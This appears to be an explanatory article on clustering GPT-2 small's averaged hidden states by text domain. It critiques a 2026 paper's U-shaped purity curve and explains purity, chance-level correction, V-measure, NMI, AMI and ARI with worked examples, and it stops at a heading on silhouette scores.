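# Where GPT-2 encodes the domain of a text: clustering averaged activations layer by layer, and what cluster purity measures

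## What does it mean to look for domain information in GPT-2's layers?

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. Given the beginning of a text, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps, or layers. The numbers for a news report differ from the numbers for a film dialogue, and researchers want to know which layer shows the difference most clearly. One method is to average the numbers over each text, use an algorithm to group the texts by their averages, and compare the groups with the known kinds of text at each layer. Shivnath Tathe did this in *LACE* (2026), a paper chiefly about networks that grow while they learn, and reported a U-shaped curve, with the groups matching the kinds of text well in early and deep layers and less well in between. Interpreting such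 a curve requires some knowledge of what a layer of GPT-2 holds, how averaging and grouping affect it, and what counts as a kind of text.

### How GPT-2 small processes a text

GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to the *GPT-2* documentation page from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library many researchers use to run the model. OpenAI released the model in several sizes. *Beyond Importance* (2026), a study of transformer components, reports that the smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 blocks, 124 million parameters, and a width of 768, meaning that each token's list holds 768 numbers. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 axes.

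GPT-2 first looks up each token's vector in a table that holds one learned vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It then adds a learned vector for the token's position in the text, up to position 1,024, and passes the sum to the first block.

Each block then performs two operations, which D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, sets out for GPT-2 small. Attention comes first: twelve attention heads, each producing 64 numbers, gather information for a token from that token and the ones before it. A feed-forward network follows. It treats every token separately, expanding the 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinking them back to 768. Neither operation replaces the token's vector. Each adds its result to what was already there:

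new vector = old vector + operation(normalised old vector)

The vector is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After block 6, a token's vector equals its starting vector plus twelve additions, two from each block. The starting vector's contribution stays in the sum unless later additions cancel it, though they may well be much larger. Information that becomes hard to find in the middle of the network may still be present.

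GPT-2's attention lets each token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the first token's vector doesn't depend on any other token at any layer. If a text opens with "The", the vector for "The" is the same after block 12 whether the text goes on to describe a court case or a football match. Later tokens have more context, so an average over a whole text combines vectors computed with anywhere from almost no context to a lot of it.

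### Thirteen states, and why the last is different

A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token at a given depth. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, but the Transformers library returns 13 hidden states per token because it includes the starting vector. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, from a 2020 release of the library, shows that the program saves the current vector just before it runs each block, which gives the first twelve hidden states. After block 12, it applies the final layer normalisation and then saves the thirteenth.

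| State | What it holds | Final normalisation applied? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Token vector plus position vector, before any block | No |
| 1 to 11 | Running sum after blocks 1 to 11 | No |
| (not returned) | Running sum after block 12 | No |
| 12 | Running sum after block 12, then normalised | Yes |

"Layer 5" will mean state 5, the running sum after block 5. Papers differ on this, and "all 12 layers" may mean states 1 to 12 or states 0 to 11. The resulting curves are offset by one step, and only the first range includes the normalised state.

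The Hugging Face documentation makes the difference easy to miss. Its GPT-2 entry lists one hidden state for the embeddings (the starting vectors) and one for the output of each layer, with no mention of normalisation. A general page, *Model outputs*, does warn that some models normalise or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it. Hugging Face's code for GPT-2 does this, normalising the output of block 12 before saving it as state 12. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports the same arrangement in two newer model families, Qwen2 and Llama.

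How much could one extra operation matter? The formula for layer normalisation, which *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives for GPT-2, amounts to this:

LN(x) = γ · (x − mean of x) / σ(x) + β

Here x is one token's vector, σ(x) is the standard deviation of its 768 numbers (with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero), and γ and β are learned lists of 768 numbers each. The operation subtracts the vector's mean from each coordinate, divides by σ(x), then scales and shifts each coordinate by the fixed amounts in γ and β.

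For example, the made-up vector (1, 2, 3, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives roughly (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). The vector (10, 20, 30, 60) gives the same result, even though it is ten times as large.

The formula implies two effects on a text's average, though neither has been measured here. First, a token with a very long vector pulls the average toward itself in states 0 to 11, but in state 12 every token has the same length, about 27.7 (the square root of 768), before γ stretches it. Second, γ gives some coordinates more weight than they had one step earlier, so the distances between texts change even if block 12 added nothing of interest. Measuring distance by angle does not remove the problem, because both changes happen to each token before averaging. A jump or drop that appears only at state 12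 may therefore come from the normalisation. To make state 12 comparable with the others, an experimenter can record the output of block 12 directly or apply the same normalisation to every state.

### From hidden states to groups and labels

A text of 200 tokens has 200 vectors at each layer, and a text of 50 tokens has 50. To compare the two, researchers usually reduce each text to a single vector, most simply by mean pooling: they add up the hidden states of all tokens and divide by the number of tokens. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 768, and a three-token text had the states (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2). The pooled vector is

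((1 + 3 + 2) / 3, (4 + 0 + 2) / 3) = (2, 2)

A text whose three tokens all had the state (2, 2) would give the same pooled vector, so pooling discards the order of the tokens and the differences among them. Some studies average over only part of the text; Tsatsos uses the last 8 tokens of each prompt.

At state 0, no token has yet received anything from another, so the pooled vector is the average of the token vectors plus the average of the position vectors. For texts of equal length, the position part is identical, and clusters reflect only vocabulary, meaning which tokens the texts contain and how often. When lengths differ, the position part differs too, which can help separate domains whose texts tend to be long from those with shorter texts.

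Many experiments then shorten the pooled vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The experimenter keeps the first few directions and drops the rest. *LACE* keeps 32 numbers per text out of 768. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it keeps large differences between texts whether or not they relate to domain.

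Clustering groups vectors by how close they are to one another, again without labels. In k-means, a common method, the user fixes the number of groups. The algorithm places that many centres, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until little changes. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, preferred a Gaussian mixture model, which lets a sentence belong partly to several groups, because a sentence may mix domains. Other methods, including the one in *LACE*, use a distance threshold and open a new group whenever a text is too far from every existing centre, so the number of groups depends on both the data and the threshold. The experimenter uses the labels only at the end, to score how well the groups match the domains, for example by purity, the share of texts that belong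 to the most common domain in their group.

Unlike clustering, a linear probe uses labels from the start. It is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, adds an offset, and chooses a label by the sign of the result, for example "news" if it is positive and "dialogue" if it is negative. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, then test the probe on other texts. The language model itself does not change. A probe can give near-zero weight to every coordinate that does not help, which a clustering algorithm cannot do.

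### What the word "domain" covers

Nobody has a sharp definition of a domain. Aharoni and Goldberg call the usual notion vague and over-simplistic. Their example is "medical text", which can mean biomedical research papers or conversations between doctors and patients. These have little in common beyond their subject. The familiar labels also describe different properties of a text. "Medical" names a topic, "dialogue" a form and "news" a kind of publication, so a text can be both medical and a dialogue.

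In practice, most experimenters define a text's domain by its source. Aharoni and Goldberg quote Koehn and Knowles (2017), who define a domain as a corpus from a specific source, which may differ from other corpora in topic, genre, style or level of formality. This definition is convenient because the source already labels every text, but it combines several kinds of difference in one label. Aharoni and Goldberg worked with five such corpora: film and television subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and related files.

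Clustering the sentences with BERT, a language model in which tokens draw on context from both sides, put some of them in a group dominated by another corpus, often for good reason. The subtitle "I am Spa'am, high priest of the boars" went to the Koran group, and a line from the legislation about viruses and virus-like organisms went to the medical group. The group dominated by subtitles included 372 sentences from other corpora, and 61.2 percent of these contained personal pronouns or question marks, compared with 40 percent of sentences in the whole collection. Topic seems to explain where the boar priest subtitle went, and conversational style seems to explain where the sentences with questions went. An evaluation by source label still counts all these sentences as errors.

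The opposite problem is that groups can match the labels for a reason nobody intended. A sceptic might say this is harder to spot, and more worrying in practice than in principle.

Corpora differ in sentence length, punctuation, line breaks and file-conversion artifacts, all of which affect the tokens. If the clusters closely match the source labels, then the pooled vectors reflect some difference between the sources. Further tests, such as comparing texts on one topic from two sources, are needed to tell whether that difference is in topic, style or formatting.

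### Readable, clustered and used

In a literal sense, every layer of GPT-2 contains the domain. The model computes all later states from state 0, which in principle identifies every token of the text, so state 8 can't contain any information about the domain that state 0 lacked. This argument rests on the architecture, not on an experiment. A curve over depth can therefore show where domain information takes a form that a particular tool can detect in a pooled vector, but not where the information first appears. The phrase "GPT-2 encodes domain in layer 5" is often used for three separate claims.

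It can mean that the domain is readable there: a simple classifier, given the pooled vector from layer 5, can identify the domain of a new text. This is often easy to achieve because vocabulary alone reveals so much about the domain. Tsatsos, whose probes detect harmful requests, therefore trained a second classifier on the prompt text alone. The scores are AUC values, the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, with 0.5 for guessing. On prompts written so that safe and unsafe requests both contained alarming words, the text classifier scored 0.728 and the probes 0.878 to 0.931. On a second collection, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so for one of the four models the probe did only slightly better than the text classifier. Legislation and film subtitles differ far more in wording than those prompts, so a probe that tells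 them apart is weaker evidence that the hidden states encode more than vocabulary.

Saying that texts cluster by domain is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can read their domain. It requires domain to be among the largest differences between the vectors. Consider four invented texts with two numbers each: two news texts at (0, 1) and (100, 1), and two dialogues at (0, 0) and (100, 0). The second number gives the domain without error, so a probe could easily find it. But k-means with two groups splits the texts by the first number, which might reflect something like length, and puts one news text and one dialogue in each group. Using PCA to reduce each text to a single number would keep the first and drop the second, and then no probe could recover the domain either. So a probe may read the domain perfectly from the original vectors even when the groups match the labels poorly. When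 the groups do match the domains, knowing a text's group is enough to name its domain.

To test whether the model uses domain information, an experimenter has to remove or change that information in the hidden states, let the remaining blocks run, and see whether the predictions change. Probes and clustering only observe the hidden states, and Tsatsos says that the study runs no causal test. In GPT-2 small, D'Souza found that a small subset of neurons carried most of what a classifier needed to tell stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences, yet switching off high-impact neurons had minimal effect on how likely the model was to produce stereotypes. This does not prove that GPT-2 ignores the information, since other neurons may also carry it, but it shows that a model does not necessarily rely on the neurons a classifier relies on. The model could also use domain information that does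 not produce clusters. A difference as small as the one in the second number of the four invented texts could still affect the prediction of the next token if later blocks respond strongly to it.

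## What did the 2026 GPT-2 experiment do and report?

The GPT-2 experiment is a small part of *LACE*, a paper Tathe released in March 2026. *LACE* is mainly about a network that learns from one kind of data after another and adds dimensions when its loss, a measure of its errors, jumps and stays high. Tathe used the GPT-2 clustering only as a diagnostic, to argue that some layers of a deep network may need more capacity than others.

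### From 600 texts to one score per layer

The 600 samples came from three domains, which Tathe labels scientific, news and dialog. The analysis covers 12 layers, so the model is evidently GPT-2 small. For each layer, Tathe

1. averaged the hidden states of each sample's tokens;
2. used PCA to shorten each averaged vector from 768 numbers to 32;
3. grouped the shortened vectors with "online K-means", using a cosine distance threshold of 0.15;
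4. compared the groups with the domain labels and computed their purity.

Online k-means, unlike ordinary k-means, takes the texts one at a time. If the nearest group centre is within the threshold distance, the text joins that group and the centre moves a little toward it. Otherwise the text starts a new group, so the number of groups can differ from layer to layer.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles, regardless of their lengths. A distance of 0.15 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees.

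Tathe's layer numbers run up to 12, so they probably correspond to states 1 to 12 and leave out state 0. Tathe thanks the Hugging Face Transformers community in the acknowledgements, so layer 12 may also include the final normalisation. The normalisation could distort the end of the curve, but it can't explain a rise that begins several layers earlier.

### The reported curve

Purity was high in the early layers, fell to 0.67 in layers 3 to 7, and recovered in layers 8 to 12. A purity of 0.67 means that about 400 of the 600 texts belonged to the most common domain in their cluster. Purity would also be 0.67 if two of three equally large domains merged completely.

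The purity and number of groups for each layer appear only in an appendix figure, which has one scatter plot per layer and a colour for each domain. Readers need both numbers because splitting texts into more groups tends to raise purity even when the hidden states are no better separated. Each plot shows only two of the 32 PCA directions that Tathe used for clustering, so colours that overlap on the page may still be far apart in the clustered data.

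In a toy experiment in the appendix, Tathe also ran k-means on synthetic data with three known patterns and plotted the resulting clusters next to the true ones. This is a sensible check on the clustering but provides no evidence about GPT-2.

### Why would purity fall and then recover?

Tathe proposes that early layers separate the domains by vocabulary, attention in the middle layers mixes information across tokens, and late layers separate the domains again by meaning. This is an interpretation of the measured purity scores.

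The first part is plausible, because scientific writing and casual conversation use different words, and averaging over tokens preserves much of that difference. State 0 would be the natural place to check, since the pooled vector there reflects little besides vocabulary and length. If Tathe's layers are states 1 to 12, the curve omits state 0.

The second part of the explanation has a gap. Attention only combines tokens within the same text, so it isn't obvious why it should make news look more like dialogue. It also operates in every block, including the early and late ones, where purity was high. For the explanation to work, the middle blocks would have to add enough information common to all three domains, perhaps about grammar, to outweigh the differences between them. They may well do so, but this argument is based on GPT-2's architecture, and the purity scores don't show what the middle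 blocks add.

Late layers might separate texts by meaning, but they might also do so by form, such as the back-and-forth of a dialogue, or by the same vocabulary that was available from the start. An experimenter could shuffle the words in every text, which destroys most of the meaning and leaves the word counts unchanged. If purity in layers 8 to 12 stayed high, vocabulary would be enough to explain it. (A fall would be harder to interpret, since GPT-2 saw little shuffled text in training.)

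Tathe also infers that the middle layers need more capacity, apparently because a layer that fails to separate the domains lacks room for them. However, every hidden state in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so the middle layers are as wide as the early ones, where the same texts clustered well. Low purity could also occur in layers that don't need more capacity. If the middle blocks mostly do processing common to all domains, separating the domains there may not help, and extra width for each domain would go unused.

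In the main experiments in *LACE*, which used sequences of 10 to 50 synthetic domains, the network grew only at the boundaries between domains. This is evidence that a jump in loss can indicate when to add capacity. The jump doesn't show which layer is too narrow, because the loss is a single measure for the whole model. A direct test would be to widen the early, middle or late layers of a GPT-2 model by the same amount in separate runs, train each version on the three domains, and compare the losses.

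### What the description leaves out

*LACE* gives the main settings but omits several details that could change the curve, including where the texts came from. Its bibliography lists three datasets, which are Wikipedia, a collection of Python code, and a set of conversations called Persona-Chat. Persona-Chat could have supplied the dialogues, but none of the three is a news corpus or a collection of scientific papers. Many of the paper's other domains are synthetic, and Tathe doesn't make clear whether these 600 samples are too. Synthetic texts often follow a few templates, and 200 variations on the same ten sentences would cluster very easily but provide much less evidence than 200 separate articles.

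Tathe also doesn't report how many samples each domain contributed. An even split would be 200 each. The more one domain dominates a collection, the higher the purity of even a meaningless grouping, so the same score is less impressive if the split was uneven.

The paper also doesn't give the length of the samples or specify which tokens entered the average. The first token matters most, because its vector becomes extremely large in GPT-2's middle layers and can dominate the average of a whole text. Padding matters too, because programs that process several texts together usually fill up the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. If a 20-token dialogue is padded to the length of a 100-token news report and the padding is included, 80 percent of the tokens in the dialogue's average are padding, and the texts might cluster by length.

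Most of the missing details would have fit in a sentence or two. *exploring the evolution and migration of different layer*, a LessWrong post that compares GPT-2's layers visually, specifies that one of its plots uses 400 random texts from a film review dataset and a news dataset, up to 50 tokens per text, and all 13 hidden states. Its results aren't comparable with Tathe's because it keeps the tokens separate instead of averaging them.

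*LACE* reports no repeated runs. The order in which the texts are processed could affect purity more than chance variation in the sample. If each of the 600 texts is treated as an independent draw, the standard error for a purity of 0.67 is about 0.02 (a rough calculation that is not in the paper). To illustrate the effect of order, three vectors might point at 0, 23 and 37 degrees, with a limit of 32 degrees for joining a group and a centre that moves to the group's average direction. In that order, the second vector joins the first and the centre moves to about 11 degrees. The third is then about 26 degrees away, so all three form one group. If the vector at 37 degrees comes second, it is too far from the first and starts its own group. The vector at 23 degrees then joins that group because it is closer, so the same vectors form two groups. Running the analysis on about 20 random orders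 would show whether the dip in the middle layers is stable.

### Missing comparisons

The curve also has no chance level, which is the purity the same groups would get if the labels were shuffled at random. The number of groups may change with depth, so an experimenter would need to calculate the chance level for each layer.

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026), which analyses the activations of a model that handles both images and text, does include a chance level. It uses kNN purity, which depends on whether a vector's nearest neighbours share its label, so its scores can't be compared with Tathe's. With three domains (mathematics, medicine and remote sensing), grouping by domain scored above chance for both images and text. For text tokens, though, grouping by part of speech scored slightly higher than grouping by domain. All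 the scores were higher than in an earlier comparison with more classes, which the paper attributes to the smaller number of classes. *LACE* also has only three domains, so some of its high purity in early layers may have the same cause.

A word-count baseline would be at least as useful. The experimenter would represent each text by how often it contains each word, then apply the same PCA, clustering and scoring as for the hidden states, giving a single score to compare with all 12 layers. If word counts alone matched the purity of the early layers, the purity of those layers would show little more than that scientific, news and dialogue texts use different words. If the late layers scored clearly higher than word counts, Tathe's claim about meaning would be more convincing. Tsatsos's text-only classifier served the same purpose for probes.

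### Code and replication

*LACE* links to no code, and there seems to be no later version or published replication of the GPT-2 analysis. Tathe was more thorough in another paper from the same month, *True 4-Bit Quantized Convolutional Neural Network Training on CPU* (Tathe, 2026). It describes a method for training image classifiers with very low-precision weights and presents the implementation as fully open-source. The full method reached 92.21 percent accuracy on a standard set of small images, and Tathe found that removing one component at a time lowered this to between 82.5 and 87.3 percent.

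The GPT-2 analysis would benefit from the same treatment. An experimenter could skip PCA, try several thresholds or leave the first token out of the average, and check whether the U shape remains after each change. For now, anyone who repeats the experiment has to make their own choices about texts, token handling and sample order. If the new curve looked different, it would be hard to tell whether the original result was fragile or the two experiments had measured different things.

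## What does a purity score measure?

Tathe's curve for GPT-2 consists of one purity score per layer. The formula for purity is

purity = (1/N) × (sum, over all groups, of the largest domain count in the group)

N is the number of texts. *LACE* uses this formula, which is the standard one. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a page from a 2008 textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, applies it to 17 documents in three clusters. These are its counts, with domain names in place of the crosses, circles and diamonds of the original:

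| | News | Scientific | Dialogue | Largest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The largest counts add up to 12, so purity is 12/17, or about 0.71.

Purity depends only on the largest count in each row, not on which classes the rest of the group comes from. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) illustrates this with two groupings. In both, every group holds five items, three of them from one class, so purity is 0.6. The other two items come from two different classes in the first grouping and from the same class in the second. The second is tidier, and the score the paper proposes is higher for it, at 0.39 compared with 0.14.

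### How low and how high purity can go

With K domains, purity is never below 1/K. A group of n texts must contain at least n/K texts from its most common domain, because K counts that were all smaller than n/K couldn't add up to n. Over all N texts, the groups' largest counts therefore add up to at least N/K, and dividing by N gives a purity of at least 1/K. With three domains, for example, every grouping scores at least 0.33. Stanford NLP lists the lower bound as 0, which is true but looser than 1/K.

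The minimum is higher when the domains differ in size. The largest domain count in each group is at least the number of texts there from the collection's biggest domain, so purity can't fall below that domain's share of all the texts. If 402 of 600 texts were news, purity would be at least 0.67 at every layer, even if the clustering put all the texts in one group. Without the domain sizes, the minimum for Tathe's curve is unknown.

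Purity reaches 1 when no group mixes domains. A clustering that separates the domains perfectly scores 1, but so does one that puts every text in its own group, which requires no information about the texts.

Between these extremes, splitting a group can raise purity but never lower it. If the most common domain in a group has m texts, a split divides these texts between two parts. The largest domain count in each part is at least the number of these texts it contains, so the two parts' largest counts add up to at least m. Splitting group 3 of the table into its two news texts and its three dialogues raises the sum of the largest counts from 12 to 14, and purity from 0.71 to 0.82. Separating three news texts from the rest of group 1 leaves purity unchanged.

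A clustering with more groups can still have lower purity. If a clustering with ten groups wasn't made by splitting the groups of one with five, either could score higher. Rosenberg and Hirschberg say only that purity is likely to improve as the number of groups grows.

### Very different groupings can score 0.67

Take 600 texts, with 200 from each of three domains. The scores below follow from the formulas and are not measurements of GPT-2.

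Suppose the clustering puts all 200 news texts in one group and all 200 scientific texts and all 200 dialogues in another. Purity is (200 + 200) / 600, or 0.667. The clustering has separated news from the other two domains but has not separated those two from each other.

Now suppose we ignore the hidden states and pair the texts at random, making 300 groups of two. For any text, 199 of the 599 possible partners have the same domain, so about a third of the pairs match. Roughly 100 matching pairs contribute two texts each to the sum, and 200 mixed pairs contribute one each. Purity is again about (200 + 200) / 600, or 0.667, with a standard deviation of only about 0.014 across random pairings.

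A purity of 0.67 can therefore come from a clustering that separates one domain without error or from one that contains no information about domain. To tell which, a reader needs to know at least how many groups there were.

Other groupings give the same score. There could be three groups, each with 134 texts from one domain and 33 from each of the others, which would mean that all three domains overlap somewhat. Or the distance threshold could leave 300 texts each in a group of its own and put the other 300, 100 from each domain, into one large group. Two domains merging is perhaps the most natural explanation of Tathe's result, but the score alone can't distinguish it from these alternatives. If the domains were equally large, a single group containing everything would score 0.33, so that can be ruled out.

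### Finding the chance level

An experimenter can find out how much of a purity score is due to the number and sizes of the groups by shuffling the labels:

1. Keep the groups exactly as the clustering produced them.
2. Shuffle the domain labels among the texts, so that each domain keeps its total.
3. Compute purity with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and take the average.

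The average purity across the shuffles is the chance level. The experimenter can also count how many shuffles reach the purity of the real labels. If hardly any do, the groups are related to domain in some way. This procedure assumes that groupings are random, except that the number of groups and the size of each are fixed. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2009) calls this assumption the permutation model.

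For 600 texts in three equal domains, the chance level rises steeply as the groups become smaller. These values are calculations for groups of equal size:

| Number of groups | Texts per group | Chance purity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 600 | 1 | 1.00 |

A purity of 0.67 is far above chance for three groups, moderately above it for 100, and exactly at chance for 300. Threshold clustering can produce one huge group and many tiny ones. The table is then a poor guide to chance purity, so the experimenter has to estimate it by shuffling the labels while keeping the actual groups fixed.

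The number of groups can vary between layers, and this alone can change the purity expected by chance. For example, if 600 texts were grouped without regard to domain, the early and late layers might each have 400 single texts and 100 pairs, while the middle layers had 300 pairs. Expected purity would start at 0.89, fall to 0.67 and return to 0.89, a U-shaped curve that contains no domain information. This is an extreme case, and 500 groups for 600 texts would be an odd result to leave unmentioned, but a smaller change in the number of groups would have a weaker effect of the same kind.

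Purity can also be put on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect:

adjusted purity = (purity − chance) / (1 − chance)

Random pairs score 0 on this scale. The two-group clustering that isolates news has a chance level of about 0.35 and scores about 0.49. The three overlapping groups, each with 134 texts from one domain, score about 0.48. The adjusted score therefore separates random pairs from the other two clusterings, but it can't distinguish a clustering that merges two domains from one that partly mixes all the domains.

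Shuffling also assumes that the texts are independent. If a collection contains five passages from each article, passages from the same article will probably end up in the same group because they share names and vocabulary. Purity would then exceed the shuffled level even if articles from the same domain had nothing else in common. Shuffling labels between whole articles, so that all five passages get the same label, corrects for this.

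### Homogeneity, completeness and V-measure

Purity measures only homogeneity, which is one of two properties of a good grouping that Rosenberg and Hirschberg distinguish. A grouping is homogeneous if each group contains only one domain, and complete if each domain lies within only one group. Putting all the texts in one group is perfectly complete but not at all homogeneous. If every text has its own group, the grouping is perfectly homogeneous even though it scores very poorly on completeness.

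They define both properties with entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty about a label. Entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for three equally common domains, 1 bit for two, and 0 for one.

homogeneity = 1 − H(domain | group) / H(domain)

completeness = 1 − H(group | domain) / H(group)

H(domain | group) is the average uncertainty about a text's domain for someone who knows its group, and H(group | domain) is the reverse.

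In the two-group clustering, the news group leaves no uncertainty about a text's domain. The mixed group leaves 1 bit and contains two thirds of the texts, so the average is 0.67 bits and homogeneity is 1 − 0.67/1.58, or about 0.58. A third of the random pairs match and leave no uncertainty, while the rest are mixed and leave 1 bit. The average is again 0.67 bits, so homogeneity, like purity, is the same for both clusterings.

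Completeness does distinguish the two clusterings. In the two-group clustering, a text's domain determines its group, so completeness is 1. With random pairs, knowing that a text is a dialogue barely narrows down which of the 300 pairs it belongs to, so completeness is about 0.11.

V-measure combines the two properties into one score by taking their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

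V = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

This gives 0.73 for the two-group clustering and 0.19 for the random pairs. Rosenberg and Hirschberg also allow homogeneity and completeness to have different weights, and they recommend looking at the two separately, which is probably the most useful part of the method. If a layer has high homogeneity and low completeness, its clustering has split domains into several groups, while the opposite pattern means that it has merged them.

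In the example, V-measure gives random pairs a score of 0.19 instead of 0, even though they contain no information about domain. The score of a random grouping depends on the number of groups, although the formula itself does not. This weakens Rosenberg and Hirschberg's argument that V-measure is comparable across any clusterings because its calculation doesn't depend on the number of groups.

### Mutual information and its corrections

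Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing a text's group reduces the uncertainty about its domain. It is 0.92 bits for both the two-group clustering and the random pairs, and like purity it reaches its maximum when every text has its own group. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides it by the average of the entropies H(domain) and H(group). Since H(group) grows with the number of groups, the division lowers the score of very fine groupings. NMI in this form equals V-measure with equal weights, so reporting both adds no information.

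Stanford NLP recommends NMI for comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters. Later work doesn't support this. Vinh and colleagues generated 10,000 random groupings for each of a range of group numbers and compared them with a fixed set of true labels. Average NMI rose with the number of groups, most visibly when there were few data points per group. A random solution with seven groups would therefore tend to beat a random solution with three. (They divided by the geometric mean of the entropies instead of the ordinary average, but both versions have this problem.)

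Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the average that shuffled labels would give, in the same way as adjusted purity:

AMI = (mutual information − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Its value for random groupings is 0 on average, whatever the number of groups. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) checked this with random groupings of 100 objects into 2 to 10 groups. The adjusted scores stayed within a few thousandths of 0, while the unadjusted scores changed with the number of groups.

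Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, identify two separate faults in NMI. The first concerns mutual information, which measures how much shorter a message listing every text's domain can be when the recipient already knows the groups. To use the groups, the recipient also needs a table of how many texts from each domain are in each group, and the usual formula leaves out the length of this table. If every text has its own group, the table lists every text's domain, so the formula counts information from the table as if it came from the groups. Their alternative, reduced mutual information, includes the table's length, and the score for single-text groups falls from the maximum to 0 when every domain has the same number of texts.

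The other fault is that NMI divides by a quantity that depends on H(group), and therefore on the clustering under evaluation. As a result, NMI can rank two clusterings differently from the mutual information it is based on. Jerdee and colleagues instead divide by a quantity that depends only on the true labels. Dividing ordinary mutual information this way gives essentially the homogeneity score, which did even worse than NMI in their tests because dividing by H(group) had at least partly offset the bias towards many groups. They therefore recommend changing the divisor only when also switching to reduced mutual information.

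These faults affected the results when Jerdee and colleagues compared community detection algorithms, which divide a network into groups of closely connected nodes, on artificial networks with known groups. NMI often gave the highest score to a version of one algorithm that found far too many groups, whereas reduced mutual information gave a higher score to a version that found fewer. On networks whose structure was too weak to detect, NMI scores were still positive when most of the other measures were negative.

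Jerdee and colleagues also criticise AMI because they consider the shuffled average a poor estimate of the information needed to describe the table. Most shuffled groupings spread every domain evenly over the groups, while the clusterings people evaluate tend to be at least somewhat similar to the true labels. In their tests, AMI and reduced mutual information led to fairly similar conclusions. For a three-domain experiment on GPT-2, switching from purity to either measure would probably matter much more than choosing between the two.

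### The adjusted Rand index

The Rand index is the share of pairs of texts that a clustering treats correctly, either by putting two texts from the same domain together or by keeping two texts from different domains apart. In the textbook example, 17 documents make 136 pairs. The clustering correctly puts 20 together and keeps 72 apart, so the Rand index is 92/136, or 0.68. This score can make the clustering look better than it is, because most pairs come from different domains and a clustering can keep many of them apart by chance.

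The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. Vinh and colleagues give the formula, which amounts to

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share both a group and a domain, and E is the number expected by chance. M is the average of the number of pairs that share a group and the number that share a domain. In the textbook example, 40 of the 136 pairs share a group, 44 share a domain and 20 share both. E is 40 × 44 / 136, or about 12.9, and M is 42. ARI is therefore (20 − 12.9) / (42 − 12.9), or about 0.24, well below 0.68.

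The same calculation gives 0.57 for the clustering that isolates news and 0 for the random pairs. The next table compares the scores for several groupings of the 600 texts, including two with perfect purity. All values are calculated, and those for random pairs are averages.

| Grouping | Groups | Purity | Homogeneity | V-measure (NMI) | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News alone, other two domains merged | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
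| Three overlapping groups (134, 33, 33) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Random pairs | 300 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 300 single texts, rest in one mixed group | 301 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pairs from the same domain | 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Every text alone | 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

NMI is higher when each of the 600 texts is its own cluster than when the texts form three overlapping groups, although only the overlapping groups contain any information about domain. AMI and ARI correctly give the overlapping groups the higher score.

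ARI also has a weakness, because a low score can mean either that the groups are unrelated to domain or that they are accurate but far too small. The row for same-domain pairs shows the second case. None of the 300 pairs mixes domains, which would almost never happen with random pairing, yet ARI is only 0.01 because two texts from the same domain are still almost always in different groups. The same problem could arise in threshold clustering, where a strict threshold could produce many small, accurate groups. Comparing purity with its shuffled level distinguishes the two cases, since the same-domain pairs have a purity of 1.00 and a shuffled level of 0.67.

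Rosenberg and Hirschberg raise another doubt about ARI, taken from Meila (2007). They cite simulations in which the baseline varied from 0.5 to 0.95, and ask whether a measure so unstable before normalisation can be stable afterwards. Vinh and colleagues later found that the average ARI of random groupings stayed very close to 0, which partly answers the question. But their experiments don't show whether an ARI of 0.4 represents the same degree of success in two collections with different baselines. This is less of a problem when comparing layers of one model on the same texts than when comparing studies.

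Romano and colleagues recommend ARI when the true classes are large and equal in size, and AMI when the classes are unbalanced and some are small. The GPT-2 experiment would therefore use ARI if each domain had 200 texts, and AMI if the domains had 400, 150 and 50 texts. Both scores are easy to compute from the same table of counts as purity, so an experimenter could report them together with the number of groups.

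### Silhouette: scoring the geometry

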